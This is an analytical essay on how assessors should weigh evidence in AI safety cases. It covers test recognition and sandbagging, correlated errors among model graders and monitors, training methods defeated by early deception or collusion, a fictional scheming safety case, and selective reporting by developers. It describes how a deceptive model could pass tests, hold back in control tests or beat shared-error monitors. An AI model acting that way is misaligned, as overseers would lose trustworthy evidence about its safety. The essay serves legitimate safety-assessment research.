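In the running example, even moderate recognition of tests would matter. Suppose an untrustworthy model passes every test it recognises and half of the others, while a trustworthy model passes 80% whether or not it recognises them. If the untrustworthy model independently recognises one test in five, it passes 60% of them, and ten passes leave the assessor 94.7% confident that the model is trustworthy, instead of 99.1%. If it recognises two in five, she is 79.2% confident. At three in five, both kinds of model pass equally often, so her confidence stays at 50%. If the untrustworthy model instead has a one-in-five chance of recognising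 all ten tests and otherwise recognises none, ten passes lower her confidence from 50% to 35%, because an untrustworthy model is then more likely than a trustworthy one to pass all ten.

Evaluation awareness can distort tests of ability as well as tests of honesty. When a developer tries to show that a model can't carry out a dangerous task, the model could recognise the test and fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Reading the model's reasoning helps only if the model writes down its suspicion that it is being tested. Studying its internals can reveal unwritten suspicion, but researchers who do this only during tests still don't see what the model does outside them.

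Records of real use avoid this problem because they describe the behaviour that the safety case is about. But ordinary work may offer few of the opportunities for serious harm that a test can create.

### Graders that make the same mistakes

A developer with thousands of transcripts can't have people read them all, so it uses other models as graders and monitors. A second model helps only if it catches problems the first one missed.

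In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one leaderboard, using 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, they found that this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On another, using 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions with more options each, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

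Models from the same company agreed on more of their errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. On the first leaderboard, sharing a company added about 2 percentage points to the agreement rate, while both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average added about 13. On the second leaderboard, higher accuracy added only 5 points, less than sharing a company or a basic design did.

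Some of this agreement may come from the questions. If the answer key is wrong, accurate models will agree on the correct answer, which the key marks as a mistake. But Kim and colleagues also found the effect in a third dataset, for which they had twenty models rate how well CVs matched job descriptions and compared the ratings with human ones.

Models also graded one another's answers. A grader marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake, so it overrated models less accurate than itself. It underrated more accurate models. Overrating is the dangerous error in a safety case because it turns failures into passes.

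Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity with a score that corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would agree. On yes-or-no questions, two models that are each right 90% of the time should agree on 82%. If they agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also accounts for how confident each model is in its answers, and counts two different wrong answers as disagreement.

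Goel and colleagues had nine models grade 39 models' answers to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. Graders gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Much of this was because better models both deserved higher marks and resembled the graders more. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the grader. They also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, so a better grader may make fewer errors, but those errors may be harder for another model to catch.

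Papers from 2026 measure how much a panel of graders is worth. One common estimate divides the number of graders, *n*, by a correction for the average correlation *ρ* between their errors:

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models, which makes the panel worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that the number of effective votes has an upper limit when graders are equally correlated. That limit is 1/*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between graders, so even an unlimited number of graders as similar as those nine would be worth only about 2.6 votes.

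A vote among several models is sometimes barely more accurate than the best single model, and can be less accurate. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-model panels was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Weak models also had as many votes as strong ones, which probably explains part of the shortfall.

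None of these experiments asked models to detect sabotage or deception. They show that different companies' models often share misconceptions, but an assessor can't use a correlation from a law exam in a safety case. The developer would have to plant known failures in its own transcripts and check whether its graders missed the same ones.

Shared grading errors can affect any result that a model scores, including behavioural tests, reviews of written reasoning, and deployment records in which a monitor decides what counts as an incident. They can also affect studies of internals if a model interprets the findings. They don't affect results that don't depend on a model's judgement, such as an automatic check of whether a program deleted a file. However, a model could still pass that check because it recognised the test.

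### Training methods with the same weaknesses

A developer might also argue that a model is trustworthy because several training methods have each made it safer. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked whether such methods would fail under the same conditions. If so, combining them adds little, just as a second argument adds little to a safety case if its assumptions fail together with those of the first.

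Dung and Mai compared seven methods:

- In RLHF, people rate a model's answers and training favours the answers they prefer.
- In RLAIF, an AI model does some or all of the rating, following written principles.
- In weak-to-strong generalization, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model.
- In debate, models argue before a judge.
- In representation engineering, researchers find and alter internal patterns linked to concepts such as honesty.
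- Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict but pursue no goals of its own.
- In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for AI models, then trains a model on the combined results.

They then judged which methods each of seven conditions could defeat:

| Condition | Methods it could defeat | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost of the method | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
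| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| The model becomes deceptive early in training | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow bad task causes wider misbehaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging a task is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
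| The model generalises from alignment training in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | |

RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization have all the same weaknesses, and RLHF differs from them only on collusion. A developer who used all three would therefore have far fewer than three independent reasons to trust the model. Dung and Mai recommend research on combining debate with representation engineering, a combination they think would prevent almost all of the failures. According to their table, dangerous generalisation could still cause both to fail.

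Dung and Mai base the comparison on argument rather than experiment, and they call it exploratory. An entry in the table means only that the condition gives the method a non-negligible chance of failing, so two methods can share a weakness that is likely to defeat one and unlikely to defeat the other. Some entries are also doubtful. For example, the table does not mark iterated amplification as vulnerable to deception or collusion, but Dung and Mai write in their discussion that it may be prone to both.

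Early deception matters most for a safety case because it affects both the training and the tests. A deceptive model could appear to respond to RLHF and then behave well in every test of whether RLHF had worked. The developer would have two arguments for trusting the model, and its deception would defeat both. Reading the model's reasoning would help only if the model wrote honestly about its aims. Dung and Mai doubt that methods based on a model's internals would be safe from a model that became deceptive before researchers applied them. Records of real use could eventually expose such a model, but not while it was waiting for a better opportunity.

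### Two claims resting on one method

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through a safety case for a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its code. One part adapts an argument by Google DeepMind to argue that the agent is not capable of harmful scheming, where scheming means covertly pursuing its own aims. According to this argument, scheming could cause serious harm only if the agent were both very stealthy and aware of its situation.

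Harm would require both stealth and situational awareness, so evidence that the agent lacks either should be enough. Tests of the two abilities could therefore support the safety case separately. But according to the paper's list of eighteen defeaters, both claims rest on the same proxy-evaluation method, which uses performance on simpler tasks to estimate each ability. If the agent failed those tasks on purpose, or if they were a poor guide to what it could do at work, both claims would lose their support. Barrett and colleagues rate this defeater as highly severe and leave it unresolved.

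The case also relies on controls that should prevent harm even if the agent is scheming. Several tools check its code, and physical limits on the robots restrict the damage that faulty code can do. According to the list, the agent's ability to recognize tests is a serious problem for the claim that it can't scheme, but is irrelevant to the controls. This is reasonable if people test the controls by planting faults themselves. If the agent plays the attacker in those tests, it could recognize them and hold back, and the controls would look stronger than they are.

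The controls can also share errors. The company might choose several checking tools because they look different, then find that they miss the same faults. If the agent helped write the tools, it could make the same mistakes in them as in the code they check. Barrett and colleagues therefore propose measuring whether the tools miss the same faults, and counting tools as diverse only if the agent did not work on them.

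The company is fictional and most of the evidence for its controls does not exist yet, so the exercise can't show how often such failures happen. But it does show that an assessor can find claims that share a method by tracing each one back to the procedure that produced its evidence. A fault in the proxy evaluations would not affect the physical limits. It also would not affect a study of the agent's internals or a record of its real use, if the company had either.

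### Methods that err differently

Some combinations do better. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 graders, models with different prompts, that checked labels for online shopping products. The panel was worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but it was more accurate than any of its members. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between graders from the same model family and 0.34 between graders from different families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. In the Colombian law test, at least one of the fifteen models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote often failed to pick out the correct answer.

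Differences between models can also make training more effective. In each of twelve pairs of models, Goel and colleagues trained the stronger model on the weaker one's answers. The stronger model improved more on tasks where the two had differed more before this training, presumably because each had learned things that the other hadn't.

There is less evidence that different kinds of safety result err differently. The figures for Claude Mythos Preview are encouraging, because its internal activity showed signs of evaluation awareness in many turns where its text did not. Anthropic also reports that Claude Opus 4.8's written reasoning reflects its later actions well, so reading that reasoning may still help predict behaviour. However, two measures of evaluation awareness moved in opposite directions for the same model. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.8* recounts that written mentions rose above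 those of recent models, while results from Petri, an automated auditing tool, suggested the reverse. Anthropic seemed confident that the Petri result was wrong.

Two methods can disagree because each catches what the other misses, or because one of them doesn't work. A coin toss, for example, is independent of every other test but adds no information. In Heidari and colleagues' experiment, the low correlation between the detector and the written mentions could have either explanation, since nobody knew in which cases the models had recognised the test. Researchers can tell the two explanations apart only where they know the right answer, for instance with models they have trained to deceive.

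## The dispute over many weak arguments and one strong argument

An assessor who can't measure how far her results share errors still has to decide whether to ask a developer for a few strong results or many weak ones. People have debated this choice in general terms, mostly online and mostly about questions that no experiment will settle, such as which degree pays best or which charity does the most good. They usually compare arguments rather than test results, but most of their points also apply to safety cases, because a result supports a claim only through an argument.

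### Sinick's case for many weak arguments

In *Many weak arguments vs. one relatively strong argument*, Sinick (2013) explains why he changed how he forms opinions. He trained as a mathematician and used to look for one argument strong enough to settle a question. On messy questions, such as whether donors should fund work on AI risk, his views swung as he found new evidence. He noticed that new evidence more often supported what certain other people already thought, although some of their arguments seemed to him too weak to mention. He eventually decided that they were relying on many weak arguments at once.

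His reasoning runs as follows:

1. Outside mathematics and the hard sciences, an argument that looks strong is often much weaker than it looks, because its author has overlooked something.
2. Weak arguments for a claim also fail, but they tend to fail for unrelated reasons.
3. A new objection will therefore usually remove only one of many weak arguments, while it can force someone with a single argument to start again.

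Sinick's example is the claim that a degree in a quantitative subject raises a student's earnings, and he offers six arguments for it. Graduates in these subjects earn more, well-paid jobs in finance and software need quantitative skills, and employers take such a degree as a sign of intelligence. Quantitative courses also let students test their beliefs against clear answers, the claim is conventional wisdom, and his contrarian friends have never argued against it. Each argument has an obvious reply. For instance, the graduates might have earned more anyway because they were more able or better connected.

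If each reply has a 50% chance of defeating its argument, independently of the others, the chance that all six arguments fail is one in 64, or about 1.6%. Sinick settles on about 90% confidence rather than 98.4% because some of the replies overlap. For example, the point that hard courses lower a student's grades counts against two of the six arguments.

The 1.6% is the probability that none of the six arguments survives its reply, not the probability that the claim is false. An argument that survives is still weak, and the claim could be false even if all six survived. Likelihood ratios give a better reason for his 90%. Starting from even odds, six independent arguments with a ratio of only 1.44 each would raise the probability to about 90%.

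Past failures of expert arguments support the first step. A commenter on Sinick's post gave the example of geologists who had many rough signs that the Earth was very old and judged its age better than Lord Kelvin did.

The second step is harder to defend, and Sinick agreed that it was probably the weakest part of his approach. He imagined an investor who likes a start-up because its sector is growing, her colleagues recommend the sector, the business plan looks good and impressive people work there. If the sector is in a bubble, that explains all four, because a bubble attracts money and talented people and distorts her colleagues' judgement and her own. Sinick advised her to examine how each argument might fail. If they would all fail in the same way, together they are not much evidence. So his method still requires examining individual arguments closely, which he had hoped to rely on less.

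### The objection that anyone can find weak arguments

One critic replied that wishful thinking does more damage when people use weak arguments. Someone who wants a claim to be true can easily think of several weak arguments for it, but that desire does not help her construct a rigorous one. She can also dismiss an opponent's weak arguments more easily than a strong one.

The same critic pointed out that people mostly hear the arguments of those around them. Someone whose friends all belong to one political party will know dozens of weak arguments for its policies and few against. If she counts arguments, she will always side with her friends' party. She is more likely to notice when the other side is right if she compares only the best argument from each side.

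Sinick said both problems were real but thought the first was smaller than it looked. In a follow-up post, he explained that people should list the weak arguments on both sides and compare them, rather than choose a position and then collect support for it. When a lot depends on the answer, they should ask people who disagree for the opposing arguments. He also suggested working out four to eight independent things one would expect to see if a claim were true, then checking whether they are there. This protects against wishful thinking better than a list of supporting arguments does, because some of the predictions can fail.

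He was less convincing about his own example. Nobody had sent him arguments against the claim about degrees, and he took this as a sign that few existed. But his readers had come to discuss how to reason and had little incentive to research graduate salaries for him.

The critic also objected that a few arguments may provide most of the evidence on a question, so time spent on the rest is largely wasted. The critic added that a plain list doesn't show whether a claim needs all of its supporting arguments to hold or only one. Sinick answered that four to eight arguments are manageable and often enough, and that people frequently can't tell which is the case. In the end he recommended using both approaches together.

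Both of the critic's main objections apply to a safety case, because the developer wants the claim to be true and chooses what the assessor sees.

### Ten passes and ten missing failures

Suppose a safe system passes a certain kind of test 60% of the time and an unsafe system passes it 40% of the time. Each pass has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If a developer reports ten passes and the tests are independent, the combined ratio is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. An assessor who was 50% confident that the system is safe would then be 98.3% confident.

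Now suppose the ten reported passes are genuine, but the developer ran twenty tests and left out ten failures. Each failure has a ratio of 0.4 / 0.6, or two thirds, so the ten failures cancel the ten passes. The ratio for the whole record is 1, so the assessor should still be at 50%.

An assessor who sees only the ten passes can't know about the failures, but she can ask how likely each kind of system was to produce the report, which depends on how many tests the developer was prepared to run. The table assumes that a developer submits exactly ten passes whenever it has at least ten, and submits nothing otherwise.

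| Tests the developer runs | Chance of at least ten passes, safe system | The same, unsafe system | Likelihood ratio of the report | Confidence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6% | 0.01% | 58 | 98.3% |
| 12 | 8.3% | 0.3% | 30 | 96.7% |
| 15 | 40% | 3.4% | 12 | 92.3% |
| 20 | 87% | 24% | 3.6 | 78.1% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 82% | 1.2 | 54.8% |

Two spare tests are enough to halve the ratio. With thirty tests, the report provides almost no evidence, because nearly any developer could have produced it. The table gives 78.1% rather than 50% for twenty tests because the assessor doesn't know that exactly ten passed. Fourteen might have passed, and the developer might have submitted only ten of them.

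A developer that keeps testing until it has ten passes will always get them, so a report of ten passes by itself has a ratio of 1. All the evidence comes from the number of tests it ran. A safe system needs about 17 tests on average and an unsafe one needs 25. The ratio is 58 if the developer stopped after ten tests and 1 if it stopped after 20. If it stopped after 25, the ratio is 0.13, which is evidence that the system is unsafe.

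Full reporting removes the problem in this example. Once the assessor has every result, it doesn't matter whether the developer planned twenty tests or kept testing until it was satisfied, because the exact sequence of passes and failures has the same likelihood ratio either way. She does need some assurance that the record is complete.

Pre-registration can provide this. The developer gives the assessor a list of tests before running them, along with the rules for scoring them and for stopping. If the list has twenty tests and the report has ten, the assessor can ask about the other ten. The developer could still cheat by trying out tests privately and registering only those the system passed. Running the tests outside the developer's control, or choosing them after the developer has handed over the final model, makes this harder. Neither pre-registration nor full reporting addresses a flaw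 that all the tests share.

### Selecting one strong result

A developer can also search for a single strong result, such as the clean inspection in the running example. Most inspections of a model's internals involve choices, such as which layers to examine and where to set the threshold for an alarm. Suppose the developer tries ten versions, each with an independent 1% chance of wrongly clearing an untrustworthy model, and reports only a clean result. An untrustworthy model then has a 9.6% chance of getting a clean report. The ratio falls from 100 to about 10, and the assessor's confidence falls from 99.0% to 91.3%. With a hundred versions, the ratio falls to 1.6, no better than that of one weak test.

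Searching for a strong result takes longer, though. A developer with an untrustworthy model would need, on average, a hundred independent inspections to obtain one clean result, but only twenty of the running example's weak tests to collect ten passes. Running twenty tests is also unremarkable, whereas running a hundred versions of an inspection would take effort and leave traces. The critic was therefore right that selection is a greater danger for weak evidence, at least when the strong result has an error rate that is actually low and few versions of the result exist.

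However, an assessor can sometimes detect selective reporting more easily among many results than from one. If even a safe system often fails such tests, ten passes out of ten are a sign that failures may have been left out, or that the tests may share a flaw. A single clean inspection looks the same whether it was the first attempt or the fiftieth.

### Limiting the influence of one argument

A year after Sinick's post, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell defended a similar view in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). He distinguished two ways of making a decision. In sequence thinking, a person breaks the decision into questions, makes a best guess on each, and accepts whatever follows from combining the guesses. In cluster thinking, she judges the decision from several perspectives and weights each judgment by how reliable that perspective seems.

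The two methods differ most in how they treat an uncertain argument with an extreme conclusion. Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that funds research on colonising space. A sequence thinker multiplies the small chance that the research matters by the enormous number of lives at stake, discounts the result heavily, and may still favour the space charity. A cluster thinker counts the same calculation as one argument for the space charity. Because the calculation is so uncertain, larger numbers would not give it more weight, and better evidence for vaccination can outweigh it.

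Karnofsky's main reason, which is close to Sinick's first step, is that a long chain of reasoning goes badly wrong if it contains one bad estimate or leaves out one condition. The economist Robin Hanson listed ten propositions that together favour having one's body frozen after death, and gave each a probability of 50% to 80%. If one of them should have had a probability of one in 100,000, or if Hanson forgot an eleventh with that probability, his conclusion would no longer hold. Karnofsky adds that successful forecasters combine several models and distrust any model that disagrees wildly with the others. If one part of a forecasting system differs from the rest by a factor of ten billion, the most likely explanation is a programming error.

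An assessor using Bayes' rule already limits an uncertain argument in this way if she includes her doubt about the method, as in the example of the inspection that might pass any model. Karnofsky also regards both styles as approximations to an ideal way of reasoning, and reports that when he tried to formalise that ideal, it limited uncertain arguments too. An assessor can therefore limit uncertain arguments without choosing between cluster thinking and probability.

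Karnofsky's account of cluster thinking gives no rule for counting perspectives. Ten deception tests would easily outweigh the inspection if each counted as a separate perspective, but not if they counted together as one perspective called "behaviour in tests". The right count depends on how many errors the tests share.

Karnofsky also favours "regression to normality", which means requiring stronger arguments for stranger conclusions. In a safety case, it isn't obvious which conclusion is strange. If developers normally release their models, a warning may look strange, and the assessor would then require more evidence to withhold a model than to release it. Safety cases reverse this by placing the burden of proof on the developer. Karnofsky also trusts experience with similar systems, but this is less useful for a model with capabilities no earlier model had.

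Karnofsky considers sequence thinking better than cluster thinking for finding new ideas, for discussion and for understanding a subject in depth, because it exposes each assumption to criticism. He suspects that the world needs more of it. When someone has thoroughly tested every link in a chain of reasoning, he lets the chain decide the question. He advises anyone trying to persuade a cluster thinker to reduce the uncertainty in the argument, because the lack of a known flaw isn't enough. For the inspection, that would mean trying it on a model that it ought to catch.

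Sinick had worked as an analyst at GiveWell and credited Karnofsky with helping him see his main point, and Karnofsky lists Sinick's posts as overlapping with his own ideas. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence for their view than if they had reached it separately.

### Strong evidence in everyday life

Sinick and Karnofsky both assume that really strong arguments are rare outside science. Xu disagrees in *Strong evidence is common* (2021). Someone once asked his name, and he said, "Mark Xu." He guesses that the person would then have bet at odds of 20 to 1 that his driving licence showed that name. Before he spoke, the odds on that name were at most about one to a million. His answer therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 20 million, or 73 decibans, compared with 20 decibans for the clean inspection. He argues that people get evidence of this strength all the time, for instance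 when they look up a capital city or type a sum into reliable software.

If he is right, an assessor shouldn't assume that a very large ratio is a mistake, and should check whether one observation could settle the matter before spending weeks collecting weak results.

But an answer about a name is strong evidence only because few people lie about their names. If an assessor asked a model whether it would ever betray its operators, a trustworthy model would say no, but so would most untrustworthy ones, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1.

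In a discussion copied beneath Xu's post, Marcello Herreshoff says that evidence with a huge ratio more often makes an unlikely possibility worth taking seriously than makes a likely one almost certain. Suppose one person in a thousand is an identity thief with a perfectly forged driving licence. Looking at someone's licence can then make an observer at most 99.9% sure of their name, because she can't tell the forgeries from the real ones. An inspection that might pass any model, safe or unsafe, limits confidence in the same way. The developer of a plausibly safe but unproven system needs evidence that moves safety from likely to almost certain, which is where Xu's examples help least.

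Xu had partly anticipated the difficulty in *Three Things I've Learned About Bayes' Rule*, where he wrote that he tends to estimate ratios between one to a hundred and a hundred to one when he works through the rule explicitly. He thought this might be sensible, because someone confused enough to need the calculation probably doesn't have very strong evidence. People write safety cases for questions that aren't easily settled, so assessors mostly face questions for which strong evidence is hard to get. A comment on *Weak evidence is common*, which replies to Xu's post, adds that strong evidence can turn up many times a day and still be far rarer than weak evidence.

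Satvik Beri, a data scientist in the same discussion as Herreshoff, described two errors. People become underconfident when they round strong evidence down to reasonable-looking odds. They become overconfident when they add up many small pieces of evidence and ignore the correlations between them. Readers of Sinick are more at risk of the second error, and readers of Karnofsky are more at risk of the first.

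### How people judge a mixed set of arguments

Experiments suggest that another favourable argument often makes a reader less confident, although both sides of the dispute assume that it makes her at least a little more confident.

Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley named this the dilution effect in 1981. They found that people made less extreme predictions about a stranger when given irrelevant facts along with a relevant one. For instance, someone might predict excellent marks for a student who works long hours, but only good marks after also hearing that the student has brown hair. Under Bayes' rule, an irrelevant fact has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the prediction.

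Obermaier and Koch (2024), in *The paradox of argument strength*, tested whether weak arguments dilute strong ones in the same way. Participants read an invented article or social media post in favour of a local project or a medical check-up. Some read one strong argument, and others read the same argument after three or four weaker ones. They then rated the proposal from 1 to 5. One of the local projects involved a swimming pool. The strong argument for it was that a new heating system would cut pollution and energy use, and the weak ones included removing scratches from the tiles.

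| Proposal and added arguments | People in the two groups | Rating with the strong argument alone | Rating with the added arguments | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural centre, three supposedly weak | 100 | 3.88 | 4.22 | +0.45 |
| Railway line, three weak | 115 | 3.75 | 3.47 | −0.33 |
| Swimming pool, four weak | 118 | 4.32 | 4.04 | −0.39 |
| Health check, three weak | 87 | 3.56 | 3.11 | −0.45 |
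| Health check, three of moderate strength | 81 | 3.56 | 4.07 | +0.54 |

The last column shows the difference between the ratings divided by their typical spread. Obermaier and Koch report this figure for the pool, and the others can be calculated from the averages and standard deviations they report. These effects are small to medium by the usual conventions.

The result of the first experiment, on the cultural centre, contradicted that of the second, on the railway line. Obermaier and Koch suggested that the weak arguments for the centre had not been weak enough. They came up with this explanation after seeing the results, which is a reason for some suspicion, but they then tested it properly in the health-check experiment. They had students rate 21 arguments beforehand and chose three weak ones and three moderate ones. As predicted, the weak arguments lowered support and the moderate ones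 raised it.

The evidence for dilution is fairly thin. The groups were small and the tests one-sided, and on the printed figures the drop for the railway line would miss the usual 5% threshold in a two-sided test. The weak arguments always came first, so nobody knows what would happen if the strong one did. Participants also had little at stake. A safety assessor has much more, but it isn't clear that this would protect her from dilution. Obermaier and Koch think people who care about a question may find weak arguments stronger, but an older experiment suggests the opposite. Catapano, in *15 reasons you should read this article!* (2023), recounts that when students cared about a campus policy, nine weak arguments persuaded them less than three did, while nine strong ones persuaded them more. Students who didn't care were more persuaded by nine arguments than by three, whether the arguments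 were strong or weak.

Extra arguments may also fail to help because they make the writer seem more biased as well as more expert. Catapano and her colleagues found that these two effects largely cancelled out. In their first experiment, with 369 people in the analysis, participants read either three or nine reasons to try a brand of coffee. Nine reasons made people like the coffee slightly more but no keener to try it. In the second, 374 people read one or ten positive restaurant reviews by the same customer, and ten reviews did no better than one on any measure of persuasion. In the third, 969 people read between one and ten reviews. Participants began to find repeated reviews suspicious at about three on average, because customers normally leave one. How many results are too many in a safety case would depend on the number assessors are used to seeing.

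People who argue in public about AI risk have noticed something similar. In *Important fact about how people evaluate sets of arguments*, Ronny Fernandez writes that listeners probably judge a set of arguments by its weakest argument, or by its strongest if they like the speaker. He had first suggested that they judge it by its average quality. His view comes from experience, and nobody in the discussion had tested it.

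### When a weak addition is bad news

Averaging would be a serious mistake in the running example. If the assessor trusts the methods and adds one passed test to the clean inspection, her odds should rise from 100 to 160, and her confidence from 99.0% to 99.4%. If she instead averages the two strengths in decibans, her confidence falls to 92.7%. With all ten tests added, her confidence should be 99.99%, but averaging would leave it at 70%. That is lower than the 99.0% she would have had without the ten passes, so a developer that knew she averaged would discard them.

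But readers may be right to lower their opinion. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* argues that the effect comes partly from the rules of ordinary conversation. People expect a speaker to mention only what is relevant, so they look for meaning in an irrelevant fact. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, conclude from two experiments that supposedly irrelevant facts change how well a person seems to fit a category. A detail untypical of engineers makes someone seem less like an engineer, while a typical detail can strengthen the prediction. In both accounts, readers treat the extra fact as informative.

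An assessor can also learn from a developer's choice of evidence. Suppose a developer submits the clean inspection and a survey in which its engineers say they trust the model. What the engineers say is weak evidence, with a ratio of perhaps 1.1. But suppose also that 60% of developers of trustworthy models have a second strong result, that 20% of developers of untrustworthy ones do, and that a developer with such a result would always submit it instead of a survey. The assessor can then infer from the survey that this developer has no second strong result. That absence has a ratio of 40% / 80%, or 0.5, so the survey's total ratio is 0.55. Her odds fall from 100 to 55, and her confidence falls from 99.0% to 98.2%.

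This inference depends on what she would have concluded without the survey. If she had assumed that the inspection was only a sample of the developer's evidence, the survey should lower her odds. If she already knew that the developer had submitted everything it had, she should have halved her odds before reading the survey, because a strong result was missing. The survey then raises them slightly, from 50 to 55. In the swimming-pool experiment, people who read only about the heating may have assumed that the project had other advantages just as good, while people who also read about the scratched tiles could see that it probably didn't.

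*Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* supports this reading. Its experimenters showed people simple visual evidence and asked for likelihood ratios, which they could check against the correct answers as well as against each other. They attribute the effect to what people infer when a piece of evidence is missing, not to a failure to combine the pieces they have. On this account, people's mistake is to overrate a strong item when they see it alone.

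An absurd argument can also be evidence about its author's judgement. If a developer presents the engineers' survey as proof that the model will not sabotage code, the assessor has some reason to doubt the developer's judgement in the parts of the file that she can't check. The survey would not raise this doubt if it were in an appendix and labelled as background.

Averaging is harder to justify when a developer has to submit every result. A weak result then no longer shows that the developer had nothing better to offer or can't tell good evidence from bad. The assessor can count each result according to its strength as evidence, after adjusting for flaws the results share.

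These experiments used students and members of the public, so we don't know whether professional assessors also let weak evidence dilute strong evidence. The closest study of professionals, *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2025), interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases, a broader category that includes safety cases. It asked about their practices but didn't measure how well those practices work. To judge how far to trust a case, the interviewees most often relied on review by colleagues, a search for defeaters, and checklists. They preferred qualitative methods to numerical ones, and they worried about the extra work, subjectivity and trustworthiness of the methods researchers have proposed. Nineteen interviews can't show how common these habits are.

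The three habits would expose assessors to dilution in different ways. An assessor who reads a whole file and forms an overall impression is much like the participants who read about the swimming pool. One who searches for defeaters examines one step at a time, so a weak result is less likely to affect the verdict on a strong one. One who uses a checklist avoids averaging but usually gives weak and strong results the same tick. Reviewers could test themselves with little effort by judging some files with the weakest results removed and comparing their verdicts with those of colleagues who read the complete files.

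## Rules for combining confidence across an argument

An assessor can give each claim a probability and calculate how confident she should be in the top claim, instead of trusting her impression of the whole file. To do this, she needs a rule for deriving her confidence in a parent claim from her confidence in its subclaims. In 2020, Bloomfield and Rushby multiplied together the assessor's confidence in all the claims that rest directly on evidence. By December 2025 they no longer recommended this for general use, because the result was always very low and hardly depended on how the argument worked. In their new method, they choose a rule for each step according to how its subclaims support the parent.

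### Six rules for the same three subclaims

They compare the rules on a claim with three subclaims, in which the assessor has 90%, 85% and 80% confidence. In the table, *c* is her confidence in a subclaim, *d* is her doubt, and *w* is the share of the total risk that a subclaim covers.

| Rule | Formula | Assumption | Confidence in the parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + d₃), or 0 if this is negative | All must hold, and their failures never coincide | 55% |
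| Product of confidences | c₁ × c₂ × c₃ | All must hold, and they are independent | 61.2% |
| Conditional chain | c₁ × (c₂ if the first holds) × (c₃ if the first two hold) | All must hold, and each builds on the ones before | 76.1% |
| Weighted average | w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ | Each covers a separate part of the risk | 86.5% |
| Maximum | the largest of c₁, c₂ and c₃ | Each is a leg, and the legs overlap completely | 90% |
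| Product of doubts | 1 − d₁ × d₂ × d₃ | Each is a leg, and their doubts are independent | 99.7% |

The remaining doubt ranges from 45% to 0.3%, so the choice of rule can change it by a factor of 150.

Most of that difference comes from whether the parent needs all three subclaims or only one. If it needs all three, her confidence must be between 55% and 80%, however the subclaims depend on each other. It is 55% if no two subclaims fail together, because the doubts then add up, and 80%, the same as in the weakest subclaim, if the failures coincide as much as they can. If any one subclaim is enough, her confidence is at least 90%, and it would reach 100% if the three never failed together. The ranges don't overlap, so an assessor who treats a required subclaim as sufficient on its own makes a larger error than one who misjudges how far the subclaims depend on each other.

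The conditional chain is exact, but it needs more information. To get 76.1%, Bloomfield and Rushby suppose that the second subclaim has an 89% chance of holding if the first does, and that the third has a 95% chance if the first two do. The resulting confidence is higher than under independence because the subclaims tend to hold together.

To combine legs, Bloomfield and Rushby picture the assessor's doubt as an area filled with possible concerns, some of which each leg eliminates. If the weaker leg eliminates only concerns that the stronger one has already eliminated, it adds nothing, so the combined confidence is that of the stronger leg (the maximum rule). If the legs are independent, the second eliminates the same proportion of the remaining concerns as it would have of the whole, so the combined doubt is the product of the two legs' doubts.

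The weighted average is harder to justify. In one example, a system faces two hazards. The first hazard alone accounts for 60% of the risk, the second alone for 30%, and everything else, including both at once, for 10%. If the assessor has 90%, 95% and 80% confidence in the three corresponding subclaims, the weighted average gives 90.5% confidence in the parent claim. This is right if only one of the three situations will arise. For instance, the company in the running example might want to know whether its model will behave well on the next task, which will involve either code or money.

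But the company's claim covers six months, in which the model will do both kinds of task many times, and one betrayal of either kind would make the claim false, so all the subclaims have to hold. With the percentages from the hazard example, her confidence would be 68.4% if the subclaims were independent, and at most 80% however they were related. Bloomfield and Rushby offer the weighted average for hazards, operating conditions and the components of a larger system. It suits operating conditions much better than components, which usually all have to work.

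### A second leg that lowers confidence

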